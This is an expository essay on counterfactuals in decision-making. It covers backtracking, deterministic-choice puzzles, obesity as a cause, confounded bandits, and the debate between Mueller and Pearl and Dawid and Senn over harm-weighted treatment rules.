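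A deeper problem with using backtracking counterfactuals to guide action is that they can be the same whichever way causation runs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking counterfactuals whenever each setting of the background factors produces the same values in both, even if their arrows differ. Take the rooster from Pearl and Dawid's exchange. Suppose crowing and sunrise always occur together, because crowing causes sunrise, sunrise causes crowing, or something else causes both. In all three models, if we suppose no crowing and keep the equations, there is no sunrise. A farmer who relied on this would expect silencing the rooster to prevent the sunrise. Pearl's rule gives that result only if crowing causes the sunrise.

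People seem to choose between the rules according to the question. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite 2013 experiments by Gerstenberg and others, in which participants backtracked more often when told to think about the causes of a supposed event. When asked about its effects, most did not backtrack. The philosopher Julian Reiss has argued that historians use backtracking counterfactuals, because they look for likely conditions that would have led to the supposed event without a miracle.

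*Transporting the Past* (2026) makes the same distinction. Replacing an equation suits questions about hypothetical manipulations, and backtracking suits questions about how a different situation could have come about. Someone refused a loan might ask either kind. Backtracking is reasonable if they want to know what a successful applicant with their background would have looked like. But if a bank tells them that another $5,000 of income would have got them the loan, they want to know what will happen if they raise their income, including the effect on their savings, and that question suits replacing the equation for income.

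Backtracking and non-backtracking counterfactuals can also be ends of a scale. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defines causation without structural equations, and allows or forbids backtracking by changing which variables stay fixed. This supports premise 2 as a description of language, since we can hold many different things fixed. But the objection succeeds only if every choice of what to hold fixed is equally good for deciding what to do. Someone who wants to know what an action would bring about has a reason to hold fixed whatever the action does not affect.

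### Choosing when the past settles everything

That reason runs into a puzzle if the world is deterministic. The state of the early universe and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including your choices. If you had chosen differently, either the early universe would have been different or something would have broken a law of nature. Yet your choice affects neither the early universe nor the laws. Lewis accepts that there would have been a small miracle, while the philosopher Cian Dorr accepts that the early universe would have been different.

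Gallow shows how each answer can lead to bad decisions, using bets adapted from Arif Ahmed. You are certain that the world is deterministic and that the early universe was in state c. You must take one of two bets:

| | Early universe was in state c | It was not |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Since you are certain of c, you should take a and collect $10. But someone who accepts Dorr's answer and follows causal decision theory, the view that you should choose the act that would bring about the best results, will take b and get $1, because b looks better to them whichever bet they are going to take. If they are going to take a, they think the early universe would have been different under b, so b would have paid $11, which is more than the $10 they will get. If they are going to take b, they think a would have paid nothing, which is less than the $1 they will get.

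A matching bet on whether a miracle occurs causes the same trouble for Lewis's answer. Saying that nothing would have been different doesn't help either, because every option would then be equally good.

Gallow's solution holds fixed everything the choice does not influence. In a model with your choice, the early universe and your winnings, the choice has no arrow into the early universe. If we change the choice, c stays as it was, b pays $1 and a pays $10. A separate model treats miracles the same way.

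This requires him to give up a familiar principle of logic. He accepts that if you had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle, and that the early universe would have been the same. Together these imply that you would have chosen as you did, but he does not accept that conclusion. He avoids the contradiction because no single correct model can contain the choice, the miracle and the early universe. He requires every combination of values in a model to be possible, and in a deterministic world, fixing any two of these may settle the third. His theory therefore gives no answer to whether, if you had chosen differently, there would have been either a miracle or a different past.

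Others reply that nobody could face such a decision, or that our judgements about cases this strange are unreliable. The puzzle matters little for ordinary choices, since every plausible rule predicts the same revenue from the firm's discount. But it does show that "hold fixed whatever you can't affect" is a substantive rule, and that people who use a different one can lose money.

### Must someone be able to do it?

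A stricter limit on premise 1 allows only suppositions that some action could bring about. Holland, who named the fundamental problem of causal inference, summed this up in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation". On this view, a drug can be a cause because a doctor could have withheld it, but a person's sex or race cannot, because nobody could have assigned the same person a different one.

Limiting counterfactuals to suppositions that some action could carry out makes almost no difference to decisions. *Laws of Physics* (2023) describes rational deliberation as evaluating counterfactuals whose suppositions represent different options, and every option is something an action could carry out. The limit is a bigger problem for explanation. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity, high blood pressure or an inherited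 cancer gene as causes, leaving them to study only interventions.

Obesity has become the standard test case. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate the consistency rule, under which a person's observed outcome is the one they would have if assigned the weight they already have. People can reach a body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) of 20 in many ways, which may affect mortality differently, and researchers don't know which way each person got there. Hernán and Taubman called the outcome under "a BMI of 20" too vague to support a causal comparison.

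Suppose, with invented figures, that an obese man has a 10 percent chance of dying in the next ten years. Losing weight would in itself lower that risk by 2 percentage points. If he lost the weight through exercise, strengthening his heart would lower it by another 2 points, to 6 percent. If he lost the same weight through liposuction, the dangers of surgery would add 1 point, making it 9 percent. What would his risk have been if he had not been obese?

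Pearl's answer would be 8 percent. He replied to Hernán and Taubman in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2015), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He wrote that do(x) stands for a minimal intervention, which changes X and affects other things only through X, whoever or whatever carries it out. He imagines Lady Nature raising a person's BMI without changing their diet or exercise. The effects of an exercise programme and of surgery are also well defined, but they are different quantities, and an SCM can contain all of them.

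He compares obesity to the pressure of a gas. We can change the pressure only by changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, and each of these has side effects. We still say that the pressure in a tyre affects how bumpy the ride is. Blood pressure is similar, and he asks why doctors would measure it all the time if its effects were undefined.

Pearl also explains how the 8 percent figure can be used. If one unit of obesity shortened life by 20 years, it would be worth looking hard for new ways to lose weight, even ones with side effects. If it shortened life by a month, researchers could stop looking. If obesity had no effect on anything a patient cared about, the patient could turn down a new slimming drug without asking how it worked.

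But the man needs the 6 and 9 percent figures, not the 8 percent, to choose between exercise and liposuction. Hernán and Taubman are right that a doctor should specify the treatment, but the effect of weight is still meaningful, as Pearl argues.

Whether the minimal intervention is definite depends on what the body responds to. The wall of a balloon responds to the pressure inside, however that pressure came about. But if organs respond to fat, a change in BMI alone does not determine how they respond, because two people with the same BMI can have very different amounts of fat and muscle. Pearl sets this problem aside by assuming that researchers can agree on a set of measurements that capture obesity. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal to test something similar by randomly assigning people to several treatments that cause weight loss by different mechanisms.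 If all the treatments improved health by similar amounts, weight loss itself would be the likely cause.

### "Either this or that"

"If he had not been obese" is also vague because it covers many weights, just as "if we had charged less" covers many prices. With the rival's price at 20, the firm would have taken in 3,520 at a price of 16 but only 3,100 at a price of 10, compared with the 3,200 it did take in. Whether a lower price would have raised revenue therefore depends on which lower price is meant.

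The notation do(P = p) needs a particular p. To answer the vaguer question of whether a lower price would have helped, the managers would have to say how likely each lower price was. If 16 and 10 were equally likely, average revenue would be 3,310 and a lower price would have helped. If 10 were four times as likely as 16, average revenue would be 3,184 and a lower price would have hurt. On a simple reading of Lewis's rule, the closest world with a lower price is one where the price is 19.99 and revenue is about 3,201, though few people who ask the question have that price in mind.

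Gallow gives an example in which the vagueness is harder to spot. You win money only if a die lands on 5, and it does. We could model this with two variables, whether the die lands high (4, 5 or 6) and whether it lands odd, with you winning if both are true. If we set "high" to false and keep "odd" true, the model implies that had the die not landed high, it would still have landed odd. But "not high" means 1, 2 or 3, and 2 is not odd. The model passes the simple test for overlap, since all four combinations of the variables are possible. Gallow still rejects it because both variables describe the same landing of the same die.

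Here the objection is right that the counterfactual has no definite answer until somebody makes it more precise. This is less of a problem for a choice, because a firm that decides to charge less has to set a specific price.

### Can we explain "would" without using "would"?

Goodman's match example leads to a different objection, that we can explain counterfactuals only through other counterfactuals. He wanted a rule for keeping the fact that the match was dry and dropping the fact that it did not light. He proposed keeping only facts that are "cotenable" with the supposition, meaning those that would not have been false if the supposition had been true. If someone had struck the match, it would still have been dry, but it would not have stayed unlit.

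This rule gives the right answer, but to apply it we must already know what would have happened to the match. Chateaubriand (2011) calls the rule obviously circular, and Goodman himself saw that it leads from one counterfactual to another without end.

Lewis hoped to avoid this problem by using similarity between possible worlds to evaluate counterfactuals. Gallow points out that the usual repairs to Lewis's account use causal influence to decide which similarities count. Defining causal influence by counterfactuals is then circular. Gallow doesn't consider the circularity vicious, but he would prefer to avoid it because a theory without it explains more.

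He illustrates this with a coin. You refuse a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. Most people would agree that you would have won if you had taken the bet. They assume that the coin would have landed the same way, because the bet doesn't influence the coin. Gallow tries to derive that assumption. Among possibilities not too different from ours in which you take the bet, the coin lands heads in some and tails in others, so whether you bet does not determine how the coin lands. He concludes that the bet does not influence the coin, and holds the actual result, heads, fixed. He thus uses similarity to find the causal structure, which he then uses to evaluate the counterfactual.

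Pearl starts from the equations, so he avoids Goodman's regress more simply. We know which facts about the match to keep because dryness is a cause of lighting, not the other way round. But an equation already describes how one variable responds to another, so a critic who wants counterfactuals explained without causal notions will find that Pearl has assumed what they wanted explained.

Tailcalled's post defends this starting point in reply to Chris Leong, who argued on the same forum that we can justify counterfactual reasoning only by reasoning counterfactually, and that this may be acceptable. According to tailcalled, causal processes exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, and a counterfactual is a copy of such a process that we deliberately alter to ask questions about it. Natural selection gives a partly non-circular reason to reason this way, because organisms that act on the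 real effects of their behaviour leave more descendants, and we can state that as a plain description of what happened.

The post also sketches a proof that a program that always chooses its actions by their effects will do better on average than one that sometimes doesn't. The proof assumes that the program affects the world only through its outputs, has unlimited computing power and is judged only by results. Tailcalled admits that none of these assumptions is realistic. The commenter Martín Soto objected that the argument is still circular, because we need a theory of decision to say which program does better. Tailcalled concedes that some circularity may return in the explanation of why selection favours such organisms.

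Even if the charge is sound, it does not support step 3 of the objection. Leong's circle concerns what justifies counterfactual reasoning, and Goodman's concerns what a counterfactual means. Neither gives the two managers a reason to expect different things from their rival. They can learn how the rival responds to a price cut by watching it, even if no one can define "responds" without using the word "would".

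## Does a decision ever need more than the effects of actions?

The two managers can't change the price they charged last month. They can only choose the next one, so they need to know what each price is likely to bring in. In *The meaning of counterfactuals*, Patrik Hoyer (2006) argued that every decision is like this, because anyone choosing an action wants to know P(future | do(action), see(context)), the probability of each outcome given the action and whatever they can observe beforehand. Since this is an interventional quantity, Hoyer concluded that decision makers don't need answers to counterfactual questions. He put the argument to Pearl on the blog where Pearl later defended the effects of obesity, and asked where it went wrong.

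### A good bet that lost

Hoyer imagines betting for a team on a throw of two dice. He can bet on a double six or against it, and the team wins a dollar if he is right and loses a dollar if he is wrong. A double six has a 1 in 36 chance, so betting against it earns about 94 cents a throw on average. Hoyer bets against it, and two sixes come up.

"Had I bet otherwise, I would have won" is now true. The bet doesn't influence the dice, so we keep the double six, change the bet and find that the team wins. Hoyer says any reasonable teammate would still thank him for his bet.

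If the dice are fair, this truth should not change his next bet. The next throw has its own background factors, and betting against a double six will again win 35 times in 36. Switching out of regret would cost the team $1.89 on average.

If the dice might be loaded, a double six is evidence that they are. Suppose one pair in a thousand always lands on double six. After one double six, the chance that Hoyer has such a pair rises from 0.1 percent to about 3.5 percent, and he should still bet against another. After two in a row, it is about 56 percent, and he should bet on another. He works this out from how the dice landed. The counterfactual doesn't help him determine which kind of dice he has, because it is true after every double six, whether the dice are fair or loaded.

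Hoyer can learn faster than a gambler at a slot machine, because after one throw of the dice he knows what both bets would have paid, while the gambler sees only what the chosen machine paid. But to use this, Hoyer only has to know that betting doesn't affect the dice, which is a claim about the effect of an action.

### Tomorrow's price

Hoyer's other argument starts from an example in Pearl's book *Causality*. Demand for a product depends on its price, on income and on a background factor. The price depends on demand, wages and another background factor. Pearl asked what demand we should expect if we set the price to p1, given that it is now p0. He called this a counterfactual question and wrote that such questions are typical of almost every decision.

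Hoyer adds two variables to the model, tomorrow's price and tomorrow's demand, and gives them the same equations and the same background factors as today's. The question then becomes what demand will be tomorrow if we set tomorrow's price to p1, given that we saw p0 today. We can write this forecast with do. The diagram looks like a twin network, except that the second copy represents a day that will actually come, so the firm can check the forecast.

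The substitution works only if the background factors will be the same tomorrow. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a market stall sells 100 − 2P + U items, where U is 10 on busy days and −10 on quiet ones, and half of all days are busy. The owner charges 30 on busy days and 20 on quiet ones. Today the price is 30, so today is busy, and a price of 20 would have sold 100 − 40 + 10 = 70 items. What tomorrow's sales will be at a price of 20 depends on how long busy spells last:

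| Will tomorrow be like today? | Expected sales tomorrow at 20 |
|---|---|
| Always | 70 |
| Four times in five | 66 |
| No more often than chance | 60 |

The counterfactual about today is 70 in every row, but it matches the forecast only in the first. An owner setting tomorrow's price should use the forecast. The fair dice are like the last row, since nothing about one throw carries over to the next.

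In his reply, Pearl pointed out that if the action affects z, as college affects skill, a model that doesn't represent time needs the counterfactual P(Y_x = y | z) to describe someone who observes z before acting. He added that the confusion disappears in a model with separate variables for each point in time.

This agrees with most of what Hoyer claimed about decisions. Counterfactual notation is useful to somebody who has a model without time and wants to act on what they have already seen, because it saves them from drawing a larger model. But they could ask the same question without the notation by adding the later variables to the model. Either way, they need to know which background factors will last.

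### Going against your own inclination

Some decisions seem harder to fit into Hoyer's formula because the most useful observation is what the decision maker was about to do. If a person is about to do x' but does x instead, the obvious way to describe their prospects is the effect of treatment on the treated, which has the form of a counterfactual.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, studied such a case. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates, and has to find the best machine while losing as little as possible along the way. Their casino has two machines. It has discovered that a player's choice depends on whether the player is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, and it adjusts the payout rates to exploit this. The four cases are equally common:

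| Player | Lights | Drawn to | Chance of winning there | Chance at the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Players who follow their inclination win 15 percent of the time. The law requires a 30 percent win rate, so inspectors pay randomly chosen players to use a randomly chosen machine and find that each machine pays out exactly 30 percent of the time. Standard bandit algorithms compare the machines in the same way, and they do no better than choosing a machine at random, because neither machine is better on average.

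A player can do better without knowing anything about drink or lights. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that players who notice which machine attracts them and then use the other one win 45 percent of the time. The general rule is to choose the action with the best average result among people with the same inclination. The 2015 paper calls this the regret decision criterion.

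Its simulations ran for 1,000 plays and measured regret, the winnings lost compared with an ideal player who can see the drink and the lights. A standard algorithm lost about 150 wins, one that treated the inclination as an extra observation lost 11, and the paper's own causal algorithm lost about 1. In another casino, machine 1 looked better in data from ordinary players, but machine 2 looked better in a randomised test. There the three algorithms lost about 84, 13 and 5 wins, respectively.

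Raghavan and Bareinboim later found a case where even the inclination is not enough. A woman wants to limit her time on a social media platform. Each evening she uses it on her desktop or her phone, and the company exploits what it has learned about her moods to keep her there. She also sees adverts when she logs in, for either a streaming service or food delivery. These are her average chances of keeping to her limit:

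| Strategy | Chance of keeping to the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 0.65 |
| Choose a device at random | 0.70 |
| Note her inclination, then choose the best device for it | 0.75 |
| Also log in to see the advert before choosing | 0.80 |

In their model, the advert helps because it reveals whether she is hungry. If she logs in on her desktop, she gets a food advert when she is hungry and a streaming advert when she is not. On evenings when she is hungry, following her inclination gives her a 0.75 chance, against 0.65 for doing the opposite. On other evenings, doing the opposite gives her 0.85, against 0.55 for following her inclination. She is hungry on half of all evenings, so using the advert raises her average to 0.80. Logging in on one device and spending the evening on another is a form of counterfactual randomization, since the adverts and her evening respond to different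 values of X.

### Is an inclination just more context?

All of this could still fit Hoyer's formula. A player feels drawn to machine 1, notices this, and then decides. The inclination comes before the action, so it can go under see(context) like anything else the player notices. One reviewer of the casino paper made this objection in a review published by NIPS, writing that if we can observe the inclination before the player acts, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, the standard name for a bandit in which the player sees some relevant facts before each choice.

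Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that algorithms for contextual bandits can solve the problem by treating the intention as context, and said that this was the essence of their proposal. In the paper itself, though, they deny in a footnote that the two problems are simply the same. They explain that when hidden factors affect both choices and results, not every variable is legitimate to condition on, and knowing which ones are takes a good understanding of the system.

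That caution matters when we learn from records of what other people chose to do, but not when a player notes an inclination and then tosses a coin to choose a machine. The coin is unrelated to the drink or the lights, so among plays with the same inclination, any difference between the machines' results that persists over many plays is an effect of the machines. The same holds for any other fact the player notes before the toss.

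The causal algorithm outperforms the contextual one largely because it has extra data. It started with the win rates of ordinary players, which show how often people win when they follow their inclination, so it had to learn only how often they win when they go against it. The reviewer asked why the contextual algorithm did not get these figures too. Using them requires assuming that people who are drawn to a machine and play it win equally often whether or not somebody makes them pause first. An SCM implies this through the consistency rule, but Dawid expresses this kind of claim by saying that part of a distribution is the same in two regimes.

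With two machines, the extra data can even make up for having no record of players' inclinations. Half of all players are drawn to each machine. If everyone used machine 1, 30 percent would win, but only 15 percent of those drawn to it win there. The other half must therefore win 45 percent of the time on machine 1. A newcomer could read the two published figures, 30 and 15 percent, and know to play against instinct from the first coin. This is the same subtraction that earlier gave the effect of the drug on those who took it, and the counterfactual literature deserves credit for showing why it is useful to gamblers.

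Raghavan and Bareinboim also deny that their best strategy merely uses the inclination and the advert as extra context. They tested an algorithm that does so, and it did much worse because it ignored how the variables are related. In their model, a food advert means that the woman is hungry if it appears on the desktop, and that she is not if it appears on the phone. If she logs in on a random device, an algorithm that records the advert but not the device can learn nothing from the advert. She knows her inclination, the device and the advert before she decides how to spend the evening, so if we record all three, her chance of success given them is again an ordinary forecast. The causal diagram still helps us find the strategy of logging in just to look at the adverts, and Raghavan and Bareinboim used it to prove that no strategy does better than theirs in problems of this form.

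Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, gives a general version of the argument. In his example, Doc turns a steering wheel, and Rob, a computer in the wheel, senses Doc's choice and makes the final one. We can draw the two choices as separate variables, with an arrow from Doc's to Rob's. Skalnes proves that any policy that takes the natural choice (here, Doc's) as its input has the same results as an ordinary policy in a diagram redrawn this way. He assumes that Rob senses the choice correctly and that the road doesn't change in the meantime. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee also give the intended action its own variable, but still call such policies counterfactual.

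The two descriptions can differ when there are several choices. Suppose Rob controls both the turn signal and the wheel, and overrides Doc's signal. Doc may now want to steer differently than he would have if Rob had left the signal alone. The full counterfactual is about drivers who would have signalled and steered in a certain way without any interference, and Rob can no longer observe how Doc would have steered. He can observe how Doc wants to steer now, after the override, which is what he needs to know to decide about the wheel.

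Critics of counterfactuals accept inclinations as evidence. Dawid defines a variable for the treatment someone has selected, separate from the treatment they then receive, and writes the effect of treatment on the treated as an ordinary comparison among people selected for treatment. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* allows a doctor who can observe the intention to use it "just like any other covariate". *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) adds that patients do at least as well on average if the decision takes their intended treatment into account. A recorded inclination is therefore context, so Hoyer's formula covers it.

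It can be hard to record what a doctor or patient would have chosen. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) considers treatments given in stages. Even a rule from a large and perfectly run trial can do worse than doctors, who may notice things about a patient that the trial did not measure. In the drug-and-symptom example, a trial without symptom records would advise withholding the drug from everyone, though more patients recover when doctors decide. We would like to use both the trial and the doctors' judgement. But once an algorithm makes all the decisions, doctors and patients have little reason to think about what they would have chosen, and if it keeps overruling them, what they report may become unreliable.

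Laurendeau and colleagues therefore let doctors decide until the patient's history, including the choices so far, suggests that an algorithm would do better from then on. The best rule of this kind does at least as well as the doctors alone or the usual algorithm alone. Their running example uses a trial in which 630 people with chronic back pain received one randomly assigned treatment at the start and another three months later. The trial did not record what doctors would have recommended, so they pair it with hypothetical records of 1,000 other patients whose doctors chose the treatments.

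### Questions about the past

Hoyer was also skeptical of counterfactual questions asked for reasons other than making a decision. He thought the law was flawed if it held people responsible for outcomes rather than for what they could have predicted. Suppose a drug cures all but one in ten million patients of a serious disease and kills that one. A doctor who prescribes it has made a good decision, even if the patient dies. By the same reasoning, he thought attempted murder should count the same as murder.

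Pearl agreed about the doctor, who followed accepted practice, but not about the manufacturer. He thought that if a firm sells a drug without warning that a few people are allergic to it, the family of someone who dies of the allergy should be compensated. To award compensation, a court has to find that the patient would have lived without the drug. A forecast can't replace this finding, because the court is deciding who should be paid for something that has already happened.

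Liability does affect later decisions, through what firms expect to pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million people take the drug, one dies, and the firm has to pay the family $5 million, or 50 cents per patient. If testing everyone for the allergy cost $10 each, the firm would save money by insuring itself and paying, which Pearl says is what drug makers normally do. If the test cost 10 cents, it would save money by testing. The firm needs only forecasts to make this choice, but they include forecasts of what courts will decide, and courts decide by asking a counterfactual question.

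Accident investigators also use counterfactuals. Peter Ladkin, commenting on Hoyer's post, wrote that the US Air Force uses a counterfactual to define its most serious class of accident, and that two rail divisions of Siemens use one to find the causes of product defects. He added that no two accidents in his experience were causally identical, so investigators can't just count similar cases and have to rely on expert judgement of what would have happened.

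Findings about what caused a past event inform later choices when the cause is likely to recur. If a plane would not have crashed without a cracked bolt, engineers should inspect the same bolt on other planes. The plane might also have been safe if it had left ten minutes earlier and missed a storm, but this is no reason to ban late departures. Both counterfactuals are true. The investigation identifies which possibilities to look into, but to choose between inspecting bolts and banning delays, the airline also needs to know how often each would prevent a crash and what it would cost.

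Explanations work similarly. Charlie Ortiz, another commenter, describes driving to work in his Nissan on Highway 101 and arriving late because of traffic. "Driving on Highway 101 made me late" and "driving my Nissan made me late" refer to the same journey, but only the first is a good explanation, because he would have been on time if he had taken another road but not if he had driven another car. He can see from this that the road is the part to reconsider, though whether he should take another one tomorrow depends on tomorrow's traffic.

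Hoyer asked why anyone needs to know "the cause" of a particular event, beyond what it tells them about the future. Pearl answered that this notion has no interpretation in terms of decisions. He said it comes from human intuition, which he aimed to capture in mathematics.

People also ask counterfactual questions to learn from their mistakes, as the driver who regretted taking Sepulveda did. The lesson is useful to the extent that the conditions behind the mistake persist, as with the market stall. The driver's regret is a good guide to tomorrow's route if the delay came from roadworks that will last a month, but not if it came from a burst pipe that workers have since repaired.

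*Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Pearl, 2012) describes a patient who accepted a painful dose of a serum and now wonders whether a lower dose would have worked as well. This question is about the effect of treatment on the treated. A doctor would want the same answer for the next patient about to accept the higher dose because, if such patients respond as earlier ones did, it predicts how well a lower dose would work and may change the dose. If the first patient never needs the serum again, the answer can't change anything they do, though they may still want to know.

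## Should a treatment choice count the people it would have harmed?

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug can forecast how many patients will survive with it and how many without it. Some researchers think the doctor should also consider how many patients the drug itself would kill. Mueller and Pearl argue for this with an invented drug for a deadly disease. It works equally well for men and women in a randomised trial, but a survey of patients who could choose whether to take it shows a large difference:

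| Survival rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Trial, without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survey, the 70% who chose the drug | 27% | 70% |
| Survey, the 30% who refused it | 70% | 70% |

Of all men, 21 percent refused the drug and survived (70 percent of the 30 percent who refused). The trial shows that 21 percent of men would survive if none took the drug. The refusers who survived account for all of that 21 percent, so none of the men who chose the drug would have survived without it. Similarly, 49 percent of all men chose the drug and survived, and the trial shows that 49 percent would survive if every man took it, so none of the men who refused it would have survived on it. The drug therefore saved 70 percent of the men who chose it and would have killed 70 percent of those who refused it.

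The same reasoning for women gives these response types:

| Response type | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 21% | 0% |
| Saved by the drug | 27.9% | 49% |
| Killed by the drug | 0% | 21% |
| Dies either way | 51.1% | 30% |

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a real decision to make. They also think the result gives researchers a reason to look for whatever distinguishes the men the drug would kill. If doctors could recognise those men and treat only the others, 70 percent of men would survive instead of 49 percent. The trial results alone show no difference between men and women.

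### Two rules for deciding

The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the treatment with the highest expected utility, counting only the outcome the patient will actually have. If that outcome is survival or death, the rule is to treat when

P(y | do(x)) > P(y | do(x'))

where y is survival, x is taking the drug and x' is not taking it. We can call this the survival rule. For both men and women, it recommends the drug.

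The alternative gives a utility to each combination of response type and treatment, and averages over the types. This allows a death the drug causes to count for more than a death it could have prevented. If it counts w times as much, the rule is to treat when

P(saved by the drug) > w × P(killed by the drug)

The survival rate with the drug minus the rate without it equals the share saved minus the share killed, because the drug doesn't change whether the other two types survive. So when w is 1, the two rules are the same.

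Under the harm-weighted rule, women get the drug whatever w is, because it kills none of them. Men get it if w is 2, because 49 is more than 2 × 21 = 42, but not if w is 3, because 3 × 21 = 63. The choice for men changes at a w of about 2.33.

Mueller and Pearl don't propose a particular weight in this paper. Dawid and Senn's reply, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, uses a weight of 3 to show what could follow from the maxim "first, do no harm".

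### Dawid and Senn's reply

If doctors withheld the drug from all men, 21 percent would survive instead of 49 percent, so 280 more of every 1,000 men would die. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. They point out that, in general, no rule that uses the same information about patients can save more lives than the survival rule.

This is their main reason for calling the approach "dangerously misguided". The arithmetic is right, but it settles the matter only if all deaths count equally, which supporters of the harm-weighted rule deny.

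Their other objections do not depend on how we value deaths. Like Dawid, who had made the argument since 2000, they doubt that patients have fixed response types. They also say that even knowing the exact shares of patients a treatment saves and kills wouldn't tell a doctor what to do, since somebody would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

They also doubt that real data could support the calculation, because it requires the trial and the survey to describe the same kind of patient. In the osteoarthritis study TARGET, some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at the start, and even patients on lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts. A trial and a survey would usually differ much more.

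Researchers therefore tend to apply a trial's comparisons, rather than its rates, to other groups. For example, to check whether two versions of a medicine reach the bloodstream equally well, they often test young, healthy volunteers, although the patients may be old and frail. They expect the ratio of the two versions' blood concentrations to be similar in both groups, but not the concentrations themselves.

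The survival rule needs only the direction of the drug's effect to carry over from the trial to the patient, but the calculation of how many men the drug kills depends on the rates themselves. Its lower limit of 21 percent is the difference between the 70 percent of men who survived when they could choose and the 49 percent who would survive if everyone took the drug. If the trial had recruited sicker men than the survey, we could see the same difference even if the drug killed nobody. Mueller and Pearl assume ideal studies of the same population, and acknowledge in a footnote that real trials often fall short of this.

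### What the patient would have chosen

In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) accept the example's data and argue that we can find the danger to men without response types. They use the survey in both the counterfactual analysis and the ordinary analysis, whereas Mueller and Pearl used it only in the counterfactual one.

The survey shows which treatment patients choose when left alone. By subtracting its results from the trial's, as we did for the drug and the symptom, we get the effect of the drug separately for patients who would choose it and patients who would refuse it:

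| Patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would refuse it | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose it | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would refuse it | 100% | 70% |

These are ordinary effects of an action within each group. The survival rule now recommends giving each man the treatment he wants, which lets 70 percent of men survive, compared with 49 percent if all men get the drug and 21 percent if none do. It also recommends giving the drug to every woman, including those who would refuse it, which lets 48.9 percent of women survive, compared with 39.9 percent when they choose for themselves.

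Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the agreement is general. Data from a trial and a survey of the same population show that a drug kills somebody exactly when they show that it lowers the survival rate among those who would choose it or among those who would refuse it. The share of either group that the drug kills must be at least as large as any fall in that group's survival rate, and if the rate doesn't fall, the data are consistent with the drug killing nobody in that group. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual logic is unnecessary for detecting harm.

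The same method works for the drug and the symptom. Among the 71 percent of patients whose doctors would withhold the drug, it lowers the recovery rate from 32 to 5 percent, so it must prevent recovery in at least 19 percent of the population. The equations give 22.5 percent.

Intended treatment is also the reason the example has exact answers. A trial and a survey together give the exact share killed only if, in each of the two groups, those who would choose the drug and those who would refuse it, everyone would have the same outcome under at least one treatment. In Mueller and Pearl's example, every man who would choose the drug would die without it, and every man who would refuse it would die with it. Dawid and Senn call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs". When it does occur, neither group contains both patients the drug would kill and patients it would save, so a doctor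 who knows what the patient would choose doesn't have to weigh the chance of saving him against the chance of killing him.

The two rules can still disagree despite Sarvet and Stensrud's result. Doctors may not know what a patient would have chosen, for example if the patient is unconscious. For men in that situation, the choice is again between treating everyone, with 49 percent surviving, and treating no one, with 21 percent surviving. A drug could also raise the survival rate in both groups and still kill some people in each. Neither analysis would detect that harm, but someone who uses a weight above 1 would still care how large it might be.

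### Deciding without exact figures

From the trial alone, the drug could kill anywhere from 0 to 21 percent of men, and the share it saves is 28 points higher than the share it kills. If a death caused counts three times as much as a death prevented, the net gain from treating men, compared with withholding the drug, is between 28 points, if the drug kills nobody, and −14 points (49 − 3 × 21), if it kills 21 percent and saves 49 percent.

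*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud's earlier article, notes that different ways of deciding in such a case can lead to different choices. Someone who wants the best worst case, scoring no treatment as zero, would withhold the drug to avoid the possible loss of 14. Someone who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would use it, because withholding it could forgo a gain of 28. Taking the midpoint of the range also favours the drug, with a gain of 7. The survival rule does not require choosing between these methods.

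However, a range can be narrow enough to settle the choice of treatment. Watson and Beckers (2026) point out in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that with a weight of 3, we only need to know whether the drug kills fewer than 14 percent. Dawid and Senn had used the same trial results with a different survey to show that the share killed can remain unknown. In their example, it was between 0 and 12 percent, so the harm-weighted rule recommends the drug for every value in that range.

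Watson and Beckers then consider a survey that leaves a range of 0 to 16 percent, which does not decide the matter. They narrow it by assuming that the drug never lowers any patient's chance of survival, given all the factors that affect it. The upper limit falls to 11.5 percent, so the rule recommends the drug. This is weaker than assuming that the drug harms nobody. In models like Beckers's, where chance plays a part in each patient's outcome, a patient whose chance of survival rises from 50 to 60 percent could still die on the drug when they would have lived without it.

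This changes what counts as harm. In such a model, a drug that does nothing for a patient with a 50 percent chance of survival counts as harming that patient a quarter of the time, because the patient dies with the drug half the time and, independently, would have survived without it half the time. Most people would call that bad luck. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that a weight chosen with fixed response types in mind is too strict here, and suggest using the harm from a useless drug as a reference point for setting it. Data can refute the model's assumption but not confirm it, as with the assumption that a drug harms nobody.

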